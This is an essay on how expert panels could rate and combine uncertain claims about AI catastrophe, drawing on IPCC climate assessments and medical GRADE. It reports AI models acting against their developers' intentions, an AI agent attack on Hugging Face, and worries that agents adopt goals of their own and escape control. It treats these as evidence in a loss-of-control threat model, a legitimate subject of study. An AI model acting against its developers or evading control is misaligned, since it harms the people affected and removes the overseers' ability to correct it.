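The five confidence grades are ranked, but nobody has defined how far apart they are. A panel could replace the grades with numbers and multiply those, but the result would depend on which numbers it chose. Suppose a conclusion needs three steps, each with high confidence. If the grades from very low to very high become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the product is 0.51, which is closest to the number for "medium". If they become 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.34, which is closest to the number for "low". The IPCC's definitions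 give no reason to prefer either set.

Better numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because confidence and probability behave differently over several steps. Someone tossing a fair coin can be very confident that each toss has a 50% chance of landing heads, and just as confident that the chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.1%. The probability of getting all heads falls with every toss, but the evidence for that probability remains equally good.

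Panels often grade a plain statement, such as "present methods will fail", rather than a probability. If a conclusion depends on several such statements, any of them could be wrong, so the conclusion should usually get a lower grade than they do. There is no formula for how much lower, but climate scientists and medical researchers face the same problem and have rules of thumb for it.

### A climate finding with two steps

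In September 2009, an IPCC expert meeting in Geneva discussed how scientists should trace changes in the climate, and their effects, to particular causes. *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010) sets out the resulting advice, which the IPCC did not formally review or endorse.

Researchers can sometimes test a finding as a whole, and a panel can then rate it directly. For example, one team tested whether human influence on the climate had affected the area burned by forest fires in Canada. They measured how the area varied with temperature in the fire season, used climate models to estimate how much burning human influence should have caused, and found the estimated pattern in the record of actual fires.

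For other findings, scientists have only separate studies of each link. For example, extreme heatwaves may be too rare for records to show whether they have become more frequent, but scientists may still be able to show that average temperatures have risen and that higher averages make heatwaves more likely. AI catastrophe is a more extreme case because there are no past examples.

Hegerl and colleagues recommend that authors rate each step of such a finding and then the combined result, which will generally be "similar to or weaker than the weakest step". They illustrate this with the effect of carbon dioxide on corals:

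1. More carbon dioxide in the air makes seawater more acidic and reduces its carbonate ions, which corals need to build their skeletons.
2. With fewer carbonate ions, corals build less skeleton.

The chemistry follows from well-tested laws, and measurements at sea have confirmed it. The biology is less certain because its evidence comes from experiments, and corals respond differently depending on their genes and past conditions. Hegerl and colleagues don't grade the two steps, but suppose a panel gave the chemistry very high confidence and the biology medium confidence. The conclusion that carbon dioxide reduces skeleton growth would then deserve medium confidence at most. It might deserve nearly as much confidence as the biology alone, because the chemistry adds little doubt. If both steps were doubtful, the conclusion would deserve less confidence than either step.

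Researchers found that skeleton growth had declined in more than 300 long-lived coral colonies on the Great Barrier Reef, but the sea had also been warming. To attribute the decline to the change in the water's chemistry, they would have to work out how much of it came from the heat. Neither of the two steps covers that, so a panel that rated only those steps would overlook the problem.

The steps of an argument also have to be about the same thing. If experimenters tested corals in water far more acidic than the sea will ever be, it could be true both that the sea is becoming more acidic and that acidic water harms corals, without it following that the sea will harm them. The argument for AI catastrophe has a similar gap if a panel shows that models are getting better at software tasks and then reasons about systems that surpass people in nearly every field.

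### How medicine rates several outcomes at once

Medical panels often use GRADE to rate evidence about treatments. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* describes its four levels, which are very low, low, moderate and high. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating if they find problems. They rate each outcome separately, because a trial can provide good evidence about one effect of a drug and poor evidence about another.

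When a panel needs one overall rating, it usually takes the lowest of the separate ratings. CDC's *Overall Certainty of Evidence*, part of a handbook for the committee that advises the US government on vaccines, applies this only to the outcomes the committee considers critical to its decision. Suppose the evidence that a vaccine prevents hospital stays is rated high, the evidence about serious side effects low, and the evidence about sore arms very low. If the committee considers only the first two outcomes critical, the overall rating is low.

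A vaccine can prevent hospital stays whether or not it has serious side effects, so these outcomes don't form a chain. The committee needs both findings because it must weigh benefits against harms. GRADE's rule is therefore based on what a decision requires, and it gives only limited support for using the lowest rating in an argument with several steps.

Medical tests are a closer comparison. A scan may detect cancer accurately, but it helps patients only if doctors act on the result and the treatment works. If no trial has followed patients from the scan to their recovery, reviewers have to infer the benefit from the scan's accuracy. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* treats this as indirect evidence about patients and lists indirectness among the reasons to lower a rating. (A newer GRADE Book, available since 2024, is replacing the handbook, which the group hasn't withdrawn.) The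 evidence that a scan is accurate can therefore be rated high while the evidence that it helps patients is rated low. Tests of current AI models are indirect evidence about future systems in much the same way.

Taking the lowest rating is a sensible precaution in medicine. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) advises panels to make strong recommendations generally only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. A low rating therefore makes doctors more cautious about recommending a treatment, but people might take a low rating for the argument for AI catastrophe as a reason to worry less.

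### Where the weakest-link rule goes wrong

Both fields use versions of the weakest-link rule, under which a conclusion can be rated no higher than the lowest-rated claim it needs. The rule sets only an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for the rating itself.

This rule is too generous to long chains of moderately supported steps. Suppose 80% of a panel's medium-confidence findings are true. If a conclusion needs six such findings and their errors are independent, it will be true only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A panel that gave it medium confidence would be grouping it with findings that are true 80% of the time. The rating would be fair only if the six findings tended to be wrong together, for instance because they all depended on the same doubtful assumption. The rule therefore resembles the upper limit for probabilities, which a chain reaches only in the best case.

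The rule is too strict when applied to separate routes, because a catastrophe needs either misuse or loss of control, not both. If a panel had high confidence that one route would end in catastrophe and low confidence in the other, it should have at least high confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Taking the lowest rating from both routes would give "low", and adding another poorly supported route could reduce the rating further. The panel should apply the rule within each route and then give the conclusion at least the rating of the best-supported route.

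Even that can be too strict when a lot of weak evidence points the same way. Hegerl and colleagues describe a study that combined more than 29,000 sets of observations of changes such as thawing permafrost, animals moving towards the poles and plants flowering earlier. Any one of these changes might have a local cause, but across the world they matched the pattern of warming much better than would be expected from natural variation alone. The combined finding was therefore far stronger than most of the observations behind it.

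The rule also fails if a panel includes a weak claim that the conclusion doesn't need. For example, someone might list "current models have stable goals that conflict with those of their developers" as a step towards loss of control. The evidence for that claim was too weak to give it even an illustrative rating. But a system can be dangerous without such goals, and later models could have them even if current ones don't.

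A panel can test whether a claim is necessary by supposing it is false and checking whether the conclusion could still be true by the same route. GRADE similarly leaves out outcomes that aren't critical. Panel members who favour the conclusion may declare every weak claim unnecessary, so the panel should decide which claims the argument needs before rating any of them, and publish its reasons.

### What the combined rating would mean

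How serious these failures are depends on what confidence is supposed to measure. Dethier notes that many of the people who wrote the IPCC's guidance later described confidence as a measure of how well scientists understand the subject. On this reading, the weakest-link rule makes sense. Someone who understands aircraft perfectly but knows nothing about the weather can't be confident about when a flight will arrive. Long chains are also less of a problem, because an argument with six moderately well understood steps could be moderately well understood as a whole, even if its conclusion is improbable.

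The same reading helps separate doubts that belong in a confidence rating from those that belong in a probability. Dethier suggests that when a method leaves something out, scientists should lower the finding's probability if they are fairly sure that including it would weaken the finding. If they don't know which way it would change the result, they should express the doubt as a confidence rating. In 2013, two studies implied that greenhouse gases had very likely caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming since 1951. The IPCC called this range only "likely", because the studies didn't account for every source of uncertainty.

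If worried people are more likely to become AI forecasters, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, that is a reason to lower an average of the forecasts. If nobody knows whether today's methods of controlling AI will work better or worse on stronger systems, that doubt is no reason to raise or lower the estimate, so it belongs in the confidence rating.

Dethier also notes that some of the IPCC's likelihoods come from statistical methods that measure how often a procedure would go wrong, while others come from methods that measure how strongly someone should believe a hypothesis, and that the IPCC sometimes merges the two. He concludes that a likelihood shows only how compatible a finding is with the evidence according to the best method available, and that people should take great care before using it to calculate anything about a decision. Multiplying likelihoods along a chain requires similar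 care. Probabilities for AI catastrophe mostly come from personal judgement, so they mix different kinds of measure less, but they also lack a tested method.

In *Climate Change Assessments*, the philosophers Bradley, Helgeson and Hill give a more mathematical interpretation. They start with a collection of probability curves, each showing how likely the different values of a quantity are. A panel sorts the curves by plausibility. The most plausible curves form the smallest set, and each larger set adds the next most plausible curves to the set before it. Each larger set corresponds to a higher level of confidence.

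Their example uses climate sensitivity. The two most plausible curves form the set for medium confidence, and adding three more forms the set for high confidence. To report the chance that sensitivity is above 6°C, the panel takes the lowest and highest probabilities from the curves in a set. The chance is near zero on one of the first two curves and just under 10% on the other, so the panel can say "very unlikely, with medium confidence". Adding the other three curves can widen this range but not narrow it.

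Panels can thus gain confidence by being less precise, but an estimate can be too imprecise to be informative. For example, a panel could be completely confident that the chance of AI catastrophe is between 0% and 100%.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't use this proposal coherently. If the curves estimate an objective chance in nature, confidence could be the panel's belief that the right curve is in the set. But the spread of published curves for climate sensitivity mainly reflects missing knowledge, not chance events. If the curves instead represent what the authors believe on all the evidence, nobody has a principled way to rank them, and for most climate quantities nobody has worked them out. Panels could use the curves in published studies, but each usually leaves out much of the evidence. The paper argues that scientists should combine these partial results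 into one estimate instead of ranking them.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that this criticism misunderstands them. They defend trading precision for confidence and say they never committed to one procedure for producing the ratings. They add that the IPCC used a version of the disputed procedure in its sixth report.

For AI, the objection about partial evidence is weaker, because a forecaster can try to consider everything known about the risk. The objection about ranking is stronger, because track records can't show whose estimates of catastrophe are most plausible. A panel could still report how much the range of estimates widens as more opinions are included. That would be useful, but it would measure disagreement among the people asked, who could all be wrong.

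### A worked example with ranges

An invented example shows what ranges do to a chain. Suppose a panel thinks that a loss-of-control catastrophe needs four things, and gives each a range of probabilities on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| The systems are misaligned | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Control fails | 0.1 | 0.7 |
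| The result is a catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.8 |

By the chain rule, multiplying the lowest figures in the four ranges gives 0.14%, and multiplying the highest gives 37%. The panel can't narrow this range by taking a midpoint, because the midpoint of the two results is about 19%, multiplying the midpoints of the four ranges gives about 7%, and the panel has no reason to treat either as its best estimate.

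Now suppose that researchers settle one of the steps. The next table shows how the overall range changes, using 0.9 for capability and the midpoint of the range for each of the others:

| Step that researchers settle | Lowest overall risk | Highest overall risk | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 37% | 266 |
| Capability, at 0.9 | 0.18% | 35% | 196 |
| Misalignment, at 0.45 | 0.32% | 24% | 76 |
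| Failure of control, at 0.4 | 0.56% | 21% | 38 |
| Catastrophe, at 0.45 | 0.63% | 21% | 33 |

Knowing exactly how likely AI is to become capable enough would barely narrow the result, because the highest figure for that step is only about 1.4 times the lowest. For the final step, the highest figure is eight times the lowest. The overall ratio of 266 is the product of the ratios for each step, so settling one step removes its ratio and leaves the others. The last column would therefore be the same whichever figure within a step's range turned out to be right.

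The figures are invented, but the pattern would hold in any chain where the step with the best evidence also has the narrowest range. A panel could spend years improving its estimate of AI progress and end up almost as uncertain about catastrophe as before. The research would still matter if it showed that capable systems were much less likely than the panel had thought. If their probability were, say, 0.05 instead of at least 0.7, the highest possible risk would fall to about 2%.

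In the spirit of Bradley, Helgeson and Hill's proposal, the panel could also give narrower ranges in which it had less confidence. If these were 0.8–0.9, 0.3–0.6, 0.2–0.5 and 0.2–0.6, the overall risk would lie between about 1% and 16%. The panel could then publish both overall ranges and state that it has more confidence in the wider one.

The combined range may still deserve less confidence than the ranges for the separate steps. If each of the four ranges has a 10% chance of missing the right figure, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 40%. The combined range might contain the right answer anyway, since errors can cancel out, but the panel couldn't assume that it does.

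### Applying the weakest-link rule to the ratings for AI

The illustrative ratings for AI give very different results depending on which wording of each claim the panel puts in the chain. For the loss-of-control route, it could use the versions with the best evidence or the versions that the argument needs:

| Subject | Best-supported version | Version the route needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best models complete much longer software tasks than those of early 2024 (very high) | AI will be better at AI research than the best human researchers by the end of 2030 (low) |
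| Misalignment | At least one current model has acted against its developers' intentions (very high) | Much stronger systems will be misaligned (no rating) |
| Control | Nobody today has a reliable method for controlling much stronger systems (high) | Nobody will find a method that works in time (no rating) |
| **Result of the rule** | **High** | **No rating** |

All three statements in the middle column could be true without any catastrophe. Current models might be badly behaved but too weak to threaten anyone, and researchers might learn to control stronger ones in time. The weakest-link rule would still support high confidence in catastrophe, because all three statements are well supported and the rule uses only the lowest rating among the claims the panel supplies.

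The right-hand column contains claims about the future, and the evidence for them is much more indirect. Nobody can examine a much stronger system for misalignment, so the misbehaviour of current models is only a clue to whether one would be misaligned. The column also leaves out whether companies would deploy such a system, how far the damage would spread, and whether people could recover.

"No rating" means that the panel lacked the evidence and agreement to choose a grade, not that the claim is worse than "very low", so there is no grade to compare under the rule. A sensible extension is to leave a conclusion unrated if any claim it needs is unrated, unless the panel has direct evidence for the conclusion itself. The misuse route is also unrated, because the claim that a malicious actor could use a model to cause otherwise impossible mass harm has no rating, and catastrophe would require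 far greater harm. A panel would therefore leave the overall conclusion unrated and report "limited evidence, low agreement".

This result describes the evidence, not the size of the danger. In the invented example, the verdict would have no rating whether the risk was 0.14% or 37%. The well-supported claims keep their high ratings.

The illustrative ratings don't justify confidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe either. For that, a panel would need to be confident that at least one necessary step in each route to catastrophe is false, and no step is rated that way. For instance, the claim that present methods will keep much stronger systems under control has only a low rating. The panel would also need to be confident that it hadn't missed a route.

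Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 would probably raise the capability rating, but the overall verdict would stay unrated because the panel still couldn't rate the claims about future misalignment and control.

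## Reporting rated claims to people who must decide

Suppose a panel has rated the claims about loss of control and has to summarise its ratings on one page for a minister who is deciding whether to fund safety research, restrict some kinds of AI development, or leave companies alone. The panel can present the same ratings in several ways, each of which would give the minister a different idea of the danger.

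### Four formats for the same ratings

The panel could print a plain table of rated claims with no verdict on catastrophe. With the illustrative ratings, it would look like this:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The best AI models complete much longer software tasks than the best models of early 2024 did | Very high |
| At least one current model has acted against its developers' intentions for reasons other than lack of ability | Very high |
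| Nobody today has a reliable method for keeping much stronger systems under control | High |
| By the end of 2030, AI will be better at AI research than the best human researchers | Low |
| Present methods will fail on much stronger systems | Low |
| Present methods will keep much stronger systems under control | Low |
| Nobody will find a method that works in time | No rating (limited evidence, low agreement) |

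A minister can see from the table that the evidence is good for today's models and poor for future ones, which helps in choosing what research to fund. But the minister has to work out what the claims imply together, and three high grades at the top can make the argument look mostly proven. The table also leaves out steps the panel didn't rate, such as whether companies would deploy a dangerous system.

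**Adding an overall rating.** The panel could add a last row that gives "AI will cause a catastrophe" no rating (limited evidence, low agreement). This follows from the weakest-link rule, and it makes readers less likely to infer a verdict from the three high grades. However, people may remember only this row. A newspaper could truthfully report that scientists can't rate the risk of AI catastrophe without mentioning the well-supported findings.

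The panel could instead write a conditional statement: "If companies deploy systems much stronger than today's, and those systems are misaligned and resist correction, people could permanently lose control." The minister learns how the danger would arise and which conditions to prevent, but not how likely those conditions are. A panel can also make such a statement less likely to be wrong by adding conditions, but with enough of them it becomes true by definition, as in "If AI permanently takes all power from people, people will have permanently lost power."

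A probability range with a confidence rating might read "between 0.14% and 37%, low confidence", using the invented figures for a loss-of-control catastrophe. This is the only one of the four formats that gives the minister numbers to weigh against the cost of a policy. But it doesn't show which steps make the range wide, so the minister couldn't tell that better forecasts of AI progress would hardly narrow it. The IPCC's rules also wouldn't allow a report to give this range as a finding, because the evidence is limited and agreement is low, but the report could still print it as the opinion of a group of forecasters, clearly separated from its own findings.

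### How the IPCC reported sea-level rise

Panels can also combine formats, as the IPCC did for sea level. In the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, Allan and colleagues project with medium confidence that the sea will likely rise 0.63 to 1.01 metres above its 1995–2014 average by 2100 if emissions are very high. This range leaves out some poorly understood processes that could make ice sheets break up quickly. They report the possible effect of those processes separately, stating with low confidence that they cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150.

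A single range covering everything would have had an upper end nearly twice as high, and readers couldn't have seen that the higher figure rested on much weaker evidence. Leaving out the ice-sheet processes might have led a planner to take 1.01 metres as the worst case. The rise could exceed that even without those processes, since "likely" leaves up to about a third of the probability outside the range.

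People with different needs can use different figures. Someone building a beach car park that will last 30 years can ignore the 2-metre case, but someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station probably shouldn't, because people may have to protect the station for a century.

In its guidelines, the IPCC asks authors to report such extremes despite the weak evidence, because an unlikely but harmful outcome can matter a great deal for policy (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019, *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*).

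An AI panel could follow this precedent by giving its main findings on harms that have already happened, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and describing catastrophe separately as a severe outcome with little evidence about its probability. The comparison is limited, because scientists can build a useful main range for sea level from processes they understand fairly well, while every complete route to AI catastrophe includes steps that nobody understands well. A panel that left those steps out would have no range to report. Engineers can also design a wall for a 2-metre rise, but nobody can work out from "people permanently lose control" how strong a safeguard has to be.

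### Storylines

A panel can make a severe case more useful by describing in detail how it might happen. Climate scientists call such a description a storyline, meaning a plausible and self-consistent course of events whose probability they don't estimate. They use storylines to describe possible futures and to study past extreme weather. The second use has caused an argument about whether storylines mislead people.

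Scientists usually connect a flood or heatwave with climate change by comparing estimates of the chance of such an event in today's climate (p₁) and in a climate without human influence (p₀), as García-Portela and Maraun explain in *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?*. The share of the risk due to human influence is then 1 − p₀/p₁. If climate change has doubled the chance of a flood, this share is 0.5, which some scholars have suggested as a threshold for legal liability.

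Climate models simulate warming and moisture fairly reliably, but changes in winds and storm tracks much less reliably. Scientists who use storylines therefore take the weather pattern that occurred as given and ask how much worse human influence made the event, not how much likelier. For example, they might find that a storm dropped a tenth more rain because the air was warmer, without knowing whether such storms have become more common. Theodore Shepherd, who supports the method, compares it to investigating an accident.

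Critics say this could overstate the effect of climate change. Warmer air can hold more moisture, so scientists who consider only heat and moisture may nearly always find that people made a storm worse, even if climate change has made such storms rarer.

García-Portela and Maraun reply that storylines can understate the effect as well as overstate it. They would understate it if climate change had made the weather pattern itself more common, because the method doesn't count that. García-Portela and Maraun add that the probabilistic method has similar problems, since it depends on the same unreliable simulations of wind. This seems a good defence of storylines as answers to a narrower question, but it doesn't help a reader who mistakes the answer for a probability.

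An AI storyline might begin with a company deploying a misaligned system much stronger than today's. It would then describe what the system could reach, how people might notice, and who could stop it. A minister might learn from this that nobody has clear authority to shut down a data centre in an emergency, which may be worth fixing even if the danger is small. But what happens after deployment is about as uncertain as the deployment itself, whereas a climate storyline sets aside the uncertain part of the problem and uses well-tested physics for the rest.

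A vivid story can easily feel like a forecast, so a panel that uses one should print the ratings for the story's starting conditions beside it. A second story with the same beginning, in which people notice the problem and recover, would also help.

### How people read confidence ratings

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 ratings in the physical-science part of the IPCC's fifth assessment report, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood ratings were "likely" or "unlikely". The most certain grades made up at most 8% of the ratings in each part of the report they compared.

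They call this tone "remarkably conservative" for a field with overwhelming agreement that people are changing the climate. They blame the IPCC's guidelines, the complexity of the research and politically motivated attacks on it.

The count probably makes the report look less certain than it is, because it leaves out findings that authors stated as plain facts and the unstated high confidence behind many likelihoods. Authors may also write more sentences about open questions than about settled ones. An AI panel that lists every open question could make its report look more doubtful even if the evidence for its main findings hasn't changed.

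Even people who study the IPCC's scales can confuse likelihood with strength of evidence. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues rank the likelihood terms by strength of evidence, with "virtually certain" and "exceptionally unlikely" at the top, so they treat a middling probability as a sign of weak evidence. But a probability near 50% can rest on excellent evidence, as it does for a fair coin. If researchers can make this mistake, a minister in a hurry might well take weak evidence to mean a low probability.

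Studies have found that journalists often use the IPCC's terms for uncertainty without regard to their official meanings, and that how people interpret the terms can depend on their linguistic background. One study argued that everyday language is unsuited to judging the joint uncertainty of several related findings. This is a particular problem for a table of rated claims without an overall verdict, because it leaves that judgement to the reader.

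Readers can't always tell which claim a rating applies to. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a 2014 article by the writer Jon Turney, quotes a long sentence from the IPCC's report on the impacts of climate change. The sentence makes two claims: the exact warming needed to trigger abrupt, irreversible changes is uncertain, but the risk of triggering them rises with temperature. It ends with "(medium confidence)", and Turney couldn't tell whether that rating covered both claims or only the second. A table with one claim in each row avoids this.

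Mistaking "low confidence" for "unlikely" matters most when a danger is severe and there is little evidence about it. The mistake is understandable, because someone with low confidence that a train will be on time usually expects it to be late. The journalism researcher James Painter told Turney that probabilities are easier to understand than confidence levels, and that policymakers who hear "low probability" may decide they needn't worry. If they hear "low confidence" the same way, a panel that reports how little it knows about a danger could accidentally reassure them.

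Painter suggests pairing a low probability with a statement of high confidence that the outcome would have major effects. That may work for melting ice sheets, but it adds little for AI catastrophe, which is severe by definition. A panel would probably do better to replace "low confidence" with "too little evidence to judge".

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues also report that members of the IPCC's core writing team proposed replacing the confidence levels with five unranked descriptions of scientific understanding: "limited", "emerging", "medium", "divergent" and "robust". None of these sounds like a low probability. "Divergent" would suit the claim that current methods will fail on much stronger systems, because experts draw opposite conclusions from the evidence they have. "Limited" would suit the claim that nobody will find a working method in time.

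A panel could test these wordings before publishing. It could give several groups of officials the same finding, worded differently for each group, and ask each official how likely they think it is. If those who read "low confidence" gave much lower probabilities than those who read "too little evidence to judge", the panel should use the second wording.

### What the AI panels do now

The scientific panels on AI mostly describe the state of the evidence in ordinary words. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, lists key developments without confidence ratings, and the executive summary of the United Nations report of July 2026 has none either.

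Ordinary words can still be precise. For instance, Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. These are two findings with different levels of support. Bengio adds in the foreword that the report draws on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, so it already includes some of the kind of material that a separate probability range would need.

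Ordinary words make findings harder to compare. The United Nations report lists seven examples of areas in which its panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It calls the evidence on whether governance measures work "thin", the evidence on AI's effects on human flourishing and autonomy "still emerging", and standardised measurement of environmental effects "lacking". A reader can't tell which of these areas has the best evidence, because the panel hasn't defined the terms.

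Disagreement among experts is also hard to express without a scale. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the 2025 International AI Safety Report noted that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. This describes low agreement well, but it doesn't show how many experts held each view.

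The panels' broadest statements about catastrophe are the least informative. The United Nations report warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". At its launch, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Both statements would be true whether the risk were 0.01% or 50%. A rating of "limited evidence, low agreement" wouldn't give a number either, but the minister would at least learn that there is too little evidence and agreement to provide one.

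The *FAQ* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the panel as an "early-warning system" that informs policy without prescribing it. Such a body often has to report a danger before the evidence is strong. Rating each claim would let it report the danger and be open about how weak the evidence is, without exaggerating it or waiting for more.

The panel came close to this in September 2026, when it published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face. According to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. The brief doesn't predict severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.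 This distinguishes low confidence from low probability in plain language.

The same press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a claim Common Dreams used in its headline, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The article also quotes a narrower finding from the brief, that the incident exposed failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and response. This finding has much better support, since investigators could examine what went wrong. Without ratings, a journalist has little reason to prefer it to the more dramatic claim.

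Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats the attack mainly as a failure to align a model, whereas they see it as a failure of corporate oversight. The two sides differ partly in emphasis, since the press release calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". It then describes a "more insidious and grave concern", that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

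Separate ratings would make this dispute clearer. The claim that OpenAI neglected basic security would probably get a higher grade than the claim about goals, and readers could check the reasons for each. Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's lack of transparency and to the choice of this incident for the first brief. A traceable account would partly answer the first objection, but ratings can't show whether a panel chose the right subject.

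### Whether decisions need an overall probability

A government that spends money on AI safety can't spend the same money on hospitals, and a minister can't compare the two using grades such as "low" and "medium". Economists usually compare policies by multiplying the harm each would prevent by the probability of that harm. On this view, a panel that reports only separate claims leaves out the overall probability of catastrophe, which is the figure the minister needs most.

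The objection is right about measures that act on the whole risk. Suppose a government is considering a ban on training any model more capable than today's. The ban would reduce the danger from both misuse and loss of control, but society would also lose whatever those models might have done for medicine, science and the economy. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends partly on the total risk, so the government has to judge that risk at least roughly.

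But many measures depend mainly on one claim. A rule that companies must isolate AI agents from the internet during cyberattack tests needs only the claim that current agents sometimes attack outside targets. The attack on Hugging Face is enough to show this. Preventing another such attack might justify the rule even if AI never causes a catastrophe, so a minister who thinks permanent loss of control is science fiction could support it.

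Even when a decision does depend on the total risk, the minister may not need an exact figure. They can work out the break-even probability, above which a measure is worth its cost. If a measure costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a disaster that does damage L, it breaks even at

p = C / (r × L)

Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, and forecasters put the probability of that disaster somewhere between 0.14% and 37%:

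| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | Yes, anywhere in the range |
| $1 billion | 1% | Depends on the true probability |
| $50 billion | 50% | No, anywhere in the range |

Only the $1 billion measure needs a better estimate. The wide range is good enough for the others, as long as it contains the true probability.

The method is less reassuring for catastrophe as defined here. If we value each of some 800 million lives at $1 million, which is less than many rich countries use when assessing safety rules, the loss comes to $800 trillion. A measure that cost $100 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would break even if the probability of catastrophe were about 0.125%, just below the bottom of the range. If the true probability were 0.01%, the measure would cost more than ten times what it was worth. So the decision can depend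 on the bottom of the range, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can tell a 1% risk from one of 0.01%.

The calculation also needs r, the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and even a perfect estimate of the overall probability wouldn't provide it. If a government pays companies to monitor their models more closely, r depends on whether monitoring will still work on much stronger systems. To judge that, a minister would have to use the separate claims about control, in which the panel reports only low confidence.
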